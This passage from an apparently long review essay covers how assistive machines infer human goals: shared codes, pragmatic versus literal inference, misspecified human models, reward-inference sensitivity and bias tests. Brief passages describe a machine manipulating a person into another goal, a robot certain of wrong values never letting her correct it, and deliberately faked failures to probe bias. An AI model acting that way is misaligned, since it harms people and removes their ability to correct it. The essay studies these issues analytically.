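Shared payoffs remove the person's reason to deceive the robot, but they don't determine which of the codes the two use. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models assistance as a game in which the person sends the robot a set of comparisons between options. The paper proves that an honest message is always her best one, because she and the robot have the same payoffs. But it also assumes that they have common knowledge of how her comparisons arise from her values. If the robot interpreted every comparison backwards, and she knew it, she would do best to send every comparison backwards, and their payoffs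 would be exactly the same as before.

Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever code stands out, as people often do with one another, and think it is important for robots to do the same. They are surely right about the two buttons. Ruth also shares a language with millions of people, and a machine that has learned it will almost always be right to take "cake" to mean cake. This knowledge is very useful because it shrinks M. The machine applies it to Ruth by assuming that she uses words and colours as other people do.

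When no option stands out, researchers have tried to do without arbitrary codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies artificial players that train separately and must then cooperate without practicing together. If each learns its own arbitrary code, they fail to cooperate. The method therefore randomly shuffles the partner's labels for equivalent situations and actions during training, so that a code based on those labels no longer helps.

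Removing arbitrary codes prevents some misunderstandings, but it can't give meaning to a meaningless button. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that when several objects remain interchangeable, removing these codes doesn't determine which object the players should coordinate on. The paper adds shared attention as a further signal. If Ruth is looking at the left-hand cup, that is a good reason to bring it to her, provided that people tend to look at what they want.

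### What if the person objects?

People usually object when a machine misunderstands them. If Ruth presses blue and the robot brings a red cup, she can shake her head, and the robot can try the other code. Such correction is the best reply to the argument so far, and it ends many everyday misunderstandings.

However, the machine also needs to know what a response such as a shake of the head means. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) study a machine that starts without this knowledge, such as a prosthetic arm that must learn to interpret its user's signals. The machine acts and observes feedback, but never sees whether it succeeded. It has to learn what to do and what the feedback means at the same time.

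It looks for a way of acting that seems to succeed more often than acting at random. Let V be the true success rate of a way of acting and V₀ the success rate of random actions. Let D measure how well the machine interprets the feedback. D is 1 if it always recognises success and failure, and −1 if it always confuses them. If the feedback depends only on whether the machine succeeded, the apparent advantage over random actions is

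(V − V₀) × D.

The product of the two factors is positive when the machine acts well and interprets the feedback correctly. It is also positive when the machine acts as badly as possible and interprets every complaint as praise, because both factors are then negative. Xie and colleagues rule out this second solution by assuming that random actions usually fail.

Suppose the machine brings Ruth one of several dishes, and she nods or shakes her head.

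| Dishes on offer | Dishes she likes | Apparent advantage, correct interpretation | Apparent advantage, reversed interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If Ruth has one favourite among ten dishes, the machine learns that a nod means yes. With two dishes, it can't tell whether a nod means yes or no. Xie and colleagues note that their assumption never holds when there are only two options and the machine's baseline is random choice. If Ruth likes nine dishes out of ten, the machine confidently learns that a nod means no and keeps bringing her the one she dislikes.

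Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, let different users give feedback in different ways. They too state that learning is impossible unless something breaks the symmetry between success and failure. They assume that, for each user, the expected rewards of all the options add up to less than half the number of options, and that at least one option is good enough to stand out. When the learner tries options at random, the success signal is then concentrated on a few options, while the failure signal is spread over many. This is reasonable for someone searching for one film among thousands, but it is an assumption about what people want, and their signals alone can't confirm it.

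Objections carry more information when they have consequences of their own. Suppose Ruth gets up, puts the red cup back and fetches the blue one, and the effort lowers her payoff by 1 unit. If she pursues her payoff, the blue cup must be worth at least 1 unit more to her than the red one. The machine can infer this without knowing what any button or gesture means, because fetching the cup changes which cup she has. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, the player corrected the assistant in much the same way by breaking a misplaced block.

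Actions that take effort can therefore show what effortless ones mean. Once the machine has seen Ruth replace the red cup several times after pressing blue, it can work out what she means by each button. But this inference is valid only if she chooses what she prefers. Her behaviour also fits someone who prefers the red cup, enjoys the effort of getting up, and always chooses what she likes less. If the machine already knew that she disliked pointless effort, it could test this explanation by offering her some and seeing whether she accepts. Calibration questions are based on this idea.

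Silence is weaker evidence. If Ruth pursues her payoff and keeps the red cup, she may still prefer the blue one by up to 1 unit. She may also have had no chance to object. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the robot can carry out its proposal, do nothing, or let the person decide. They show that if communication carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's values never lets her decide. A robot that is certain of the wrong values would therefore give her no chance to correct it.

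The machine may even have caused the silence. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix where the machine can either leave a person alone or manipulate her into pursuing some other goal. They compare three accounts that fit her behaviour in both situations:

- She is rational throughout, and what she wants depends on whether the machine has intervened.
- The machine has overridden her judgement, but by coincidence she still does exactly what she wants.
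- She wants the same thing as before, and the machine has made her act against it.

Most people would choose the last account if the machine had used drugs or propaganda, and might choose the first if it had given her useful information. Her behaviour is the same under all three accounts, so we can't tell which is right from her lack of complaints after a long interaction.

### What it takes to learn a code

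People and machines can still develop a code from scratch under the right conditions, and the learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest what those conditions are. Their machine keeps a separate record for each action the person can take. After she presses blue, it tries various responses and comes to favour those that have recently earned the most reward. It needs to know only which actions it can take and how much reward each round brings. If bringing the red cup after a blue press earns a point and bringing the blue cup earns nothing, the machine comes to treat a blue press as a request for the red cup.

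The reward determines which code the machine learns. If the numbers were reversed, with 1 for failure and 0 for success, it would learn the opposite code just as efficiently. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* takes a similar approach to gestures. In that 2019 study, a robot in a maze can detect that its teacher is pointing, but doesn't know which movement each gesture stands for. It works this out using either a reward function set in advance or praise and criticism that it already understands. In both cases, the machine learns the meaning of one signal from another that it already understands.

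Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prescribe what the person does. She computes a plan for both players from her past goals and carries out her half. The machine never sees this plan and has to learn its half from the rewards. Each change to the plan makes some of what the machine has learned out of date, so the guarantee depends on her changing it rarely. Over T rounds, the pair's shortfall from the guaranteed share of the best possible reward grows roughly as T^(3/4).

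If the person and the machine agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as about √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 100 instead of 1,000. The person announces each new plan by pressing a prearranged sequence of buttons, then presses more buttons to describe what the machine should do. With two buttons, four possible machine actions and 1,000 rounds, the announcement takes 20 presses and the description four. Whether a pair can learn as fast without prior agreement is an open question.

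The guarantee also requires the person's whole sequence of goals to be settled before the first round, so that the goals can't react to the play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this restriction matters, using a game in which the person signals one of three goals with only two signals, and the pair earn a point if the machine names the right one. Whatever the two players do, there is some goal they will get right at most half the time. If an adversary chooses such a goal every round, they earn at most half a point per round on average. The best fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have covered the two most frequent goals and earned at least two thirds of a point per round. The pair therefore average at least a sixth of a point per round less than that code, however long they play.

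Ruth may well react to the machine, though real people are not adversaries and her wishes are unlikely to change in the most awkward way possible. She might tire of blue cups just as it learns to bring them, or start pressing the other button because she thinks it has misunderstood her. Either reaction would violate the conditions under which the algorithms provably work.

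## What happens when the machine misjudges how people respond?

Suppose Ruth wants the tall shape in the block-building game and isn't trying to teach the machine anything. She can build it with her block in either place, so she chooses the side half the time. When she does, a pragmatic machine that expects a teacher with β = 10 raises the probability of the wide shape from 20 to 95 per cent, puts its own block at the side and spoils the tall shape. Among literal people, only one side block in three comes from someone who wants the wide shape, so the machine is wrong two times out of three when it is 95 per cent sure.

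Misspecification is a mismatch between the machine's model of how a person responds and how the person actually responds. The table shows how often each pair builds the right shape, assuming that one person in five wants the wide shape and that pedagogic people who want the tall one always start on top.

| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

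The literal machine always builds the tall shape, so it is right for four people in five. In a mixed population, the pragmatic machine does better only if more than half of the people teach. If only one person in ten wanted the wide shape, and the pragmatic machine expected flawless teaching, more than 78 per cent of people would have to teach for it to do better.

### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in every game where person and machine share a payoff. Let U be the average payoff, with the person named first:

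U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. The pragmatic machine is by definition the best possible partner for the pedagogic person, so the literal machine can't do better with her.
2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal machine as the literal person does. Milli and Dragan require this much of teaching, but she doesn't have to teach perfectly.
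3. The literal machine is by definition the best possible partner for the literal person, so the pragmatic machine can't do better with her.

A literal machine is therefore the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know which kind of person will use it, because its worst result is at least as good as the pragmatic machine's.

Which machine is better overall still depends on how many people teach. The pragmatic machine is at least as good as the literal one with people who teach, and the theorem doesn't give the size of any gain or loss. Milli and Dragan stress the comparison between the two mismatched pairs, but those pairs differ in the person as well as the machine, and a designer can choose only the machine. The proof also assumes that each machine has an exact model of the kind of person it is designed for, and someone who teaches in her own way fits neither model.

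### People who were told to teach

To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from the sixty participants in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had eight possible reward functions. Participants in the teaching group also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their demonstration.

Each machine picked the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability, and the researchers counted how often that choice was correct. The pragmatic machine used a reasonable model of teaching from cognitive science. In this model, a teacher values the points in the game plus a bonus, weighted by a number κ, for every increase in a literal machine's belief in the true reward. Earlier work had fitted the model's parameters to human demonstrations.

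The pragmatic machine did worst when people were simply doing the task, as the theorem suggests. Both machines did better when people were teaching, but the literal machine was still slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. The pragmatic machine therefore had no detectable advantage with the people it was designed for. It was clearly better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem is that real teachers don't behave as the model assumes.

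Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people told to teach had not taught. The literal model fit 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's hardly changed.

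They also tried a model in which each person takes each step pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best. Even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made. The pragmatic machine was right 97 per cent of the time when every simulated person had an α of 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 90 per cent when each had the α estimated for a real participant, because those estimates varied widely.

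Milli and Dragan admit that this explains only part of the result, since a pragmatic machine with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in ways the study did not identify, and the literal machine seems to handle these better. This evidence comes from a single task, though, and another model of teaching might have done better.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

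Giving the machine a more accurate model of people does not always help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic machine the mixed model, which predicted the teachers' moves much better than the original, but the machine's inferences did not improve. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer goals less accurately.

Their example uses abstract symbols, but it also works in a kitchen. Each morning Ruth wants either tea or coffee, and the machine considers them equally likely. It sees only the first thing she does. She wants tea on three mornings, and starts by opening the tea tin on two of them and filling the kettle on the other. She wants coffee on six mornings, and starts by filling the kettle on two of them and opening the coffee jar on the other four. Two models of Ruth are the same for tea but differ for coffee.

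| First action | If she wants tea (both models) | If she wants coffee (model A) | If she wants coffee (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the tea tin | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fills the kettle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opens the coffee jar | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Given what she wanted each day, model A assigns her nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model B assigns them (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so her actions are four times as probable under A as under B.

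We compare the models' inferences by the probability each gives to the nine true goals after seeing the actions. Under both models, the goal is certain once the person uses the tin or the jar, so only the three kettle mornings affect the score. Model A gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 on each of them and scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B gives coffee a probability of 2/3 each time, and coffee is the true goal on two of the three mornings, so it scores 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148.

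Model A does worse than model B, even though its probabilities match Ruth's behaviour exactly, because the machine's prior is wrong. The prior makes tea and coffee equally likely, but Ruth wanted coffee twice as often as tea, and model B's error happens to compensate. With a prior of 1/3 for tea, A would have scored 0.148 and B only 0.128. Correcting one error can therefore make the result worse if another remains.

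The same thing can happen with a correct prior if both models are imperfect. A model may predict well because it captures things unrelated to the goal, such as how fast Ruth walks, and still be wrong about the few actions that reveal what she wants. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for how well they infer goals, but say this is much harder to compute.

### When small errors stay small

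No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also prove that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error if the model is strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means the fit to the data has a single peak and falls away steeply on every side, so a slight change in the data can't move the peak far.

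A single choice shows why steepness matters. Suppose Ruth is noisily rational with β = 1 and picks cake over a bun with probability p. The inferred difference in value is then log(p/(1 − p)). If p is about 73 per cent, an error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the inferred difference by only 0.005. But if p is 99.9 per cent and the machine takes it to be 99.99 per cent, the inferred difference rises from 6.9 to 9.2. The fit is nearly flat in that range because Ruth would almost always pick cake with any difference that large.

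Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this reassuring result assumes too much. It requires a single reward function that fits the data best, but usually many fit equally well. Hong and colleagues also leave open whether strong log-concavity is common. They measure error as the plain distance between two lists of rewards, so a reward function and its exact opposite count as close whenever the numbers in both are small.

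Skalse and Abate use a different scale, on which the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are opposites. At 0.5, the two functions have almost nothing in common. The table gives Skalse and Abate's results for the noisily rational model.

| What the machine gets wrong | How far off the inferred reward can be |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | 0 |
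| The discount on later rewards, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| Where actions lead, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| How often the person takes each action, by a small amount | Almost 1 |

A wrong β does no harm here because it only rescales the rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. But these results assume the machine has access to the person's whole policy. When it must infer the goal from a single block, a wrong β can make it build the wrong shape.

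More surprisingly, an error about discounting, however small, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Suppose the machine assumes that Ruth counts a reward one step later at 0.9 of its value, and it has found a reward function that fits her behaviour. We add a bonus of 90 for every step that takes her into the park and a penalty of 100 for every step that starts there. The penalty always comes one step after the bonus, so the machine counts it as 90 and the two cancel. The new reward function therefore fits just as well. But if Ruth's real discount is 0.91, the penalty counts as 91, and each visit to the park has a net value of −1 to her. If we make both numbers a thousand times larger, the net value is −1,000. A large enough bonus and penalty can outweigh everything else in the reward.

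False beliefs about the results of actions have the same effect. If the machine believes Ruth's bus is punctual half the time, it will calculate that a reward of 100 for a punctual bus and a penalty of 100 for a late one cancel out on average. But if the bus is actually punctual 51 per cent of the time, they are worth an average of 2 to her per trip.

Few designers would let a machine infer such peculiar rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as it still includes the true one. This partly reconciles them with Hong and colleagues, since a narrow enough set may contain only one reward function that fits. The theorems show that the standard models come with no guarantee, but not that a slightly wrong discount usually does much damage.

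The last row of the table should be read with similar caution. If cake is worth 0.01 more to Ruth than a bun and β is 1, she picks the cake 50.25 per cent of the time. If the bun is worth 0.01 more, she picks the cake 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to make the machine infer the opposite preference. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate say that their proof concerns only rewards very close to zero, like these, which they consider unlikely. A mistake about someone so nearly indifferent would do her little harm, although their scale counts it in full.

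They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a noisily rational person is slightly mistaken about the task, so that her behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as her own behaviour would.

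### When people discount in an uneven way

The formula people use to discount delayed rewards seems to differ from the standard model's, not just the rate. The standard model reduces a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people's weights fall steeply at first and then more slowly, roughly as 1/(1 + kt) for a delay of t steps. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting.

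*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to Ruth at the start, so she buys the membership. Once she is at the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

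A machine that assumes Ruth discounts the future at a steady rate and makes no mistakes has to explain why she would buy a membership and then leave. If going home is worth nothing to her, the only explanation is that she likes buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind, so the machine might buy her another.

A correct model would not be enough either. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of someone who discounts unevenly does not reveal enough about the reward to determine the best policy. It isn't even clear what the best policy is, since Ruth prefers exercise when she buys the membership but prefers going home when she gets to the gym.

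### Advice that leaves people worse off

A machine that misjudges how people respond can do harm even if its model of their goals is exactly right. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) study an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done anyway.

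In their example, going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left and earns 0.5. If she ever reached the second choice, she would pick at random and earn nothing on average. The best plan is to go right twice, so an assistant that ignores the user's habits suggests that. Her expected reward is then

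(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 1/2. The danger is that she follows the first suggestion and ignores the second. At α = 0.25 she earns about 0.44, less than she would have earned with no help. An assistant that knew α would tell her to go left.

Dieckow and Murena proved that an assistant with a correct model of the user never leaves her worse off than she would be alone. They then gave the assistant wrong values of α in a navigation task on a grid. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow its suggestions. But which error is worse depends on the task. In the small example, the user loses 0.06 if the assistant assumes α is 0.8 when it is 0.3. She loses 0.24 if it assumes α is 0.3 when it is 0.8, because it steers her left when she would probably have managed both steps to the right.

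They also tested an assistant that started with no knowledge of the user and estimated her habits as it went along. When users seldom followed suggestions, this assistant did as well as one that knew their habits from the start. When a user acted at random, which its model did not account for, it did about as well as the assistant that ignored habits. All of these users were simulated.

### Language models and a literal speaker

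Language models draw pragmatic inferences without special training, so they face the same risk with people who speak literally. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested three models from 2025 in another block-building game. A speaker might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it, without giving the height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. This was always right for one speaker, but for the other it was right for only four of her twelve incomplete instructions.

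The models made the natural inference 89 to 98 per cent of the time with the speaker for whom it worked. After each attempt, they learned what the speaker had wanted. They became less confident about the literal speaker's incomplete instructions, as people do in the same task.

Bila and colleagues then let the models ask questions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question took away 5 but always brought a correct answer. A guess that is right with probability p is worth 20p − 10 points on average, while asking is worth 5, so a model should ask whenever p is below 0.75. It should therefore always ask about the literal speaker's incomplete instructions, where p is 1/3, and never ask the other speaker. But some models asked too often regardless of the speaker, and others guessed when they should have asked. The models had detected that one speaker was unreliable,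 but they used this information poorly when deciding whether to ask.

### Does a pragmatic machine leave people more control?

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac answer Milli and Dragan's objection by arguing that a pragmatic machine responds more to what a person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, which gives her more influence over the outcome. They add that it reduces the overconfidence often seen in literal machines.

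They are right about control in the block game with the numbers used so far. Ruth's block determines which shape the pragmatic machine builds, even if the machine is wrong about why she put it there, but doesn't affect which shape the literal machine builds. But literal people get the right shape 60 per cent of the time with the pragmatic machine, compared with 80 per cent with the literal one. These people have more control over the result with the pragmatic machine but don't know it. The pragmatic machine doesn't cure overconfidence either, since it was 95 per cent sure of a shape that only a third of them wanted.

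Ruth might learn from her failures. After seeing a few tall shapes spoiled, she could start on top every time, and the pair would then always succeed. On average, the pragmatic machine's success rate is 20 percentage points below the literal machine's before people learn to do this and 20 points above it afterwards. It therefore succeeds more often overall if people build more shapes after learning than before. This is a good argument for the pragmatic machine if someone will use it every day, but not if they will use it only once.

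Milli and Dragan's data don't settle the question, because their participants never saw a machine respond and so couldn't learn how to steer it. The data do show that wanting to teach isn't enough to give the pragmatic machine an advantage, since it inferred what participants wanted no better than the literal one did, even though they were told to teach and offered a bonus for doing it well. Malik and colleagues' cooking pilot, in which most people preferred the pragmatic robot, comes closer to testing what happens when people can steer the machine.

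Lazarski and Fisac also go too far when they say the benefit doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A pragmatic machine builds the tall shape every time, just like the literal machine, if it assumes a β of 1 or starts with a 99 per cent probability on the tall shape. How much control Ruth has depends on these numbers, which the designers choose.

Milli and Dragan propose making machines easier to teach instead of making them assume more about their teachers, and they suggest that simpler machines might be easier to teach. In the block game, though, the literal machine is simple and entirely predictable, and Ruth still can't get it to build the wide shape with her one block.

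## Can interaction test the model of how people respond?

A wrong model of how people respond does less damage if the machine can detect the error. The machine could change what happens to a person and see how she reacts, or observe her in situations where her goal is already known.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what a machine can learn by changing what happens. In the paper's model, a person chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which succeeds at a rate she doesn't know. Suppose Ruth's town has four bakeries, and every visit is either good or bad. After each visit, she updates her beliefs about that bakery by Bayes' rule. To choose the next one, she draws a random guess at each bakery's success rate from her current beliefs and goes where the guess is highest. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes her explore while she is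 unsure and settle on a bakery as she learns. The machine sees where she goes but not how the visits turn out.

### Two kinds of bias

A biased person in this model reasons correctly, but from a distorted record of what happened. Biechy and colleagues define two kinds of distortion.

- With a fixed bias, a good visit registers as good with probability u, and a bad visit registers as good with probability v, whatever she believed beforehand. An unbiased person has u = 1 and v = 0.
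- With confirmation bias, the distortion depends on her beliefs. Good visits always register as good. Let e be her current estimate of the bakery's success rate. A bad visit registers as good with a probability of at least γe, where γ is above 0, and as bad with a probability of at most C(1 − e)^p, where C is above 0 and p is above 1. The surer she is that a bakery is good, the less likely she is to notice a bad visit.

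Confirmation bias can keep people choosing a worse option. In one simulation, four options succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and the simulated people initially favoured the first. Of 4,000 people with confirmation bias, 1,824 got stuck on that option. After 1,000 choices, biased people had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased people by not always choosing the best option. A machine that mistook a stuck person's habit for a considered preference would help that person keep choosing the worse option.

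### The same choices in another town

Suppose Ruth has a fixed bias, with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15. If visits to a bakery are good with probability μ, they register as good with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

| | Bakery 1 | Bakery 2 | Bakery 3 | Bakery 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that are good | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Visits that register as good | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |

Vera is unbiased and lives in another town, where visits to the four bakeries really are good 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that Ruth and Vera are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices if they start with the same beliefs.

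1. Before the first visit their beliefs are the same, so they are equally likely to pick each bakery.
2. If they pick the same bakery, they are equally likely to register a good visit.
3. If they register the same result, their beliefs are the same again, and the argument repeats for the next visit.

So no method that looks only at choices can tell Ruth from Vera better than chance. The researchers simulated 10,000 people of each type and trained two standard classifiers on as many as 800 choices per person. Both classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time, as was an estimate of the best possible rule. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, did no better. A machine that also saw how the visits turned out could separate the two, because the outcomes would show whether the town or Ruth was responsible for her disappointments.

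Ruth's bias happens to leave the bakeries in the right order, so a machine that sent her to her favourite would do her no harm. But the tests also included a bias with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, which gives ν = 0.8 − 0.5μ, so the worst bakery registers as the best. Someone with this bias tends to settle on the worst bakery, and her choices look exactly like those of an unbiased person who has found the best one.

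The proof applies only to fixed biases. Whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

### Forced failures

To test for confirmation bias, the machine makes one option fail several times in a row. Suppose Ruth's belief about a bakery is equivalent to having had five good visits and one bad one, so she puts its success rate at 5/6, or 0.83. She puts the alternatives at 0.33 and 0.38. The machine sends her to the bakery 16 times and makes every visit bad. If she is unbiased, her estimate falls to 5/22, or 0.23, and she will probably go elsewhere. If confirmation bias leads her to register all 16 visits as good, her estimate rises to 21/22, or 0.95, and she will probably return.

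Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures is enough to tell the types of person apart if the person is already confident in the option and her bias is strong. With these starting beliefs, their formula guarantees 90 per cent separation after 260 failures, which means the best rule identifies the type correctly 95 per cent of the time. In simulation, about 16 failures were enough.

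A gentler version lets her choose whether to visit the bakery but makes the visit bad whenever she goes. It took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person had only 9.6 failures on average, compared with 16.1, because she soon stopped going.

These simulated people were extremely biased. With the values used, C = 0.01 and p = 2, someone with an estimate of 0.83 notices fewer than three bad visits in ten thousand. When C was 4, the simulated person noticed about one in nine at the start. The gentler test then failed to reach 90 per cent separation within 600 rounds, although the forced version still took only about 24. The only bias the researchers measured rather than assumed was much milder. When Qwen3-4B played the user, it reported a success after at most 35 per cent of failures. A test that works on people who almost never notice failure may well miss a bias this mild.

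### What forced failures can't reveal

Forced failures distinguish Ruth from Vera, because Ruth registers 15 per cent of them as good and Vera registers none. Interaction here reveals a difference that no amount of watching could, though Biechy and colleagues give no bound on how many rounds it takes.

Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can distinguish a person who has a fixed bias with v = 0 from an unbiased counterpart. Suppose Ruth always recognises a bad visit but overlooks half of the good ones, so a bakery that is good 80 per cent of the time seems good to her 40 per cent of the time. A forced failure seems bad to both Ruth and her unbiased counterpart, so their beliefs still match. Forced successes should work better, since Ruth would overlook half of them, but the proof doesn't consider those.

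A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only the kinds of people in the model. If Ruth still goes to the bakery after 16 bad cakes, she may not have registered that they were bad. Or she may like the baker, go out of habit, or want to keep a struggling shop open. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, attitudes to risk, strategic behaviour and changing goals could affect real choices. Their model assumes that everyone wants good visits, and the machine infers only how people perceive them. The test can therefore detect a bias once the goal is fixed, but it can't reveal the goal. If the machine also allowed for people who care about the baker, Ruth's return visits would be evidence both for that explanation and for her not registering that the cakes were bad.

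The researchers do not propose the test for real use. They say that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to, using evidence that people can check for themselves. They also warn that someone who sticks to her belief may be right.

### Calibration

A less disruptive approach, called calibration, is to observe Ruth where the machine already knows her goal, learn how she responds, and use that response model where her goal is unknown. In a game, researchers can assign the goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they gave players a house to build. In conversation, the machine can ask questions whose true answers it already knows. Each response rules out, or makes less likely, the response models that don't predict it from the known goal.

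Calibration can raise the ceiling of 0.95 in the earlier example, where the machine gave a probability of 0.05 to Ruth being contrary. That 0.05 is now split into a probability of 0.04 that she is contrary about everything and 0.01 that she is contrary only about her goals. Whichever type she is, she still gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time. The machine asks her simple factual questions, such as whether it is raining, and she answers them correctly.

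| Kind of person | Probability before calibration | Probability after many correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Contrary about everything | 0.04 | 0 |
| Contrary only about goals | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The new ceiling on the probability that the person is sincere is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or about 0.99. One correct answer raises the probability to 0.985, and three bring it almost to the ceiling. A thousand more would not raise it past the ceiling, because a sincere person and one who is contrary only about her goals answer factual questions in the same way.

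If Ruth consistently got the factual questions wrong, the machine would conclude that she is contrary about everything and reverse what she says about her goals. It could then become almost certain of what she wants, since nobody else in the example would get the questions wrong so regularly. Once the machine knows that someone lies consistently, it can learn as much from her answers as from an honest person's. But this works only because the example leaves out people who lie in answer to factual questions and tell the truth about what they want.

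### The transfer assumption

To get past 0.99, the machine has to make the transfer assumption, which is that a person responds by the same rule where her goal is unknown as where it is known. The machine can check part of this assumption by learning a response model from some known goals and testing its predictions on others. Accurate predictions make the assumption more plausible, but every such check uses only known goals.

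Teaching gives us a particular reason to doubt the assumption. If Ruth knows that the machine already has the answer, she has nothing to teach it, but when it doesn't have the answer, she may choose her response for its effect on the machine's beliefs. Her behaviour during calibration, when the machine has the answer, could therefore differ from her behaviour when it doesn't.

*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) describes how a person might discover and correct a system's mistake about what she wants. In its example, a car-shopping website shows a customer two cars at a time and asks which suits her better. The site assumes that customers want either a cheap used car or a luxurious one. It chooses the most informative pairs, so the customer can infer from them where its estimate of her preferences is uncertain. In simulation,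 when the site was fairly sure which group a customer belonged to, five questions were enough for her to work out its estimate roughly. When the site was undecided, twenty questions were enough to show her that, but not always its exact estimate. A customer who finds that the site has put her in the wrong group can then choose answers to correct it.

The study involved no real customers, so it doesn't show how often people reason this way. If they do, a machine could mix calibration questions, whose answers it already has, with ordinary ones so that Ruth can't tell them apart. That would remove one reason for her to answer the two kinds differently. She might still answer questions about the weather more candidly than questions about her weight.

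### Learning how people respond from data

Researchers have also tried to learn response models from large sets of examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. For each type of person, a neural network learned to predict behaviour from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The researchers then ran the network in reverse to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 examples.

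Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5 per cent of the maximum. The same method earned 79.7 per cent when it assumed that everyone was noisily rational and 67.0 per cent when it assumed perfect rationality. But the network planned less accurately than an exact model. For perfectly rational people, an exact model of their planning earned 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the learned one. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

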